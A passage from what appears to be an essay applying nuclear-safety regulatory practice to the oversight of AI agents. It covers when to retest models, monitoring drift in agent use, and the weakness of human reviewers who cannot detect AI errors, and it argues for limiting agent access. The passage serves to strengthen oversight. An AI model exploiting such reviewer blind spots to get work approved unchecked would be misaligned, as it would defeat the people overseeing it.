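If every update triggered a full review, a company might never finish one review before the next began. ONR suggests assessing what a change affects before deciding how much to test again. The bank could rerun a fixed set of difficult closures on each new model and reopen the allocation only if the results changed. It wouldn't need to reconsider the loan refusals, which the law reserves for a person.

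Users can change an agent's work without triggering anything. If staff who once used it to draft letters start asking it which customers to sue, the model, tools and instructions may all stay the same. Someone therefore has to regularly check what people use the agent for. This check is probably the most useful of the triggers, and the easiest to neglect.

### Leaving the unforeseen to people

A nuclear engineer could reply that events that nobody listed also happen at nuclear plants. The IAEA's expert group expected the operator to become a "situation manager" for this reason. On this view, a company can let the agent do the familiar work and send the rest to a person, so it doesn't need to predict every task.

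The reply has merit, but it depends on what the person knows. Reactor operators train for years on one plant. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that operators can memorize a control circuit's logic and readily tell when it isn't working as expected, while many AI systems give users little information about how they reach an output. Even when an event in a reactor is unforeseen, the crew understands the physical system and usually knows what a safe state would be.

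Someone who approves an agent's work may have none of these advantages. If the agent has analyzed a tax question better than its user could, the user can't find a subtle mistake by thinking harder. Adelard warns that operators won't be able to see some AI failures, so a company can't assume operators will intervene. Sending every unfamiliar problem to a person could therefore give the hardest cases to someone who understands them less well than the agent does.

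The person may still know things the agent doesn't, such as how much risk they will accept and who will have to answer for the result. A company could leave those questions to the person and check the analysis another way, such as with a tax specialist or a separate calculation. The waste-sorting plan divides the work this way, since a person can read a radiation detector without being better than the AI at recognizing objects.

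Some new reactors may be safe without anyone having to act, and the NRC staff's review also describes a proposal by nuclear researchers to assess how well such designs withstand human mistakes. A company could assess an agent the same way by assuming that the reviewer approves the worst request the agent could make. If the result would be a disaster, the agent has too much access, no matter how careful the reviewer is.
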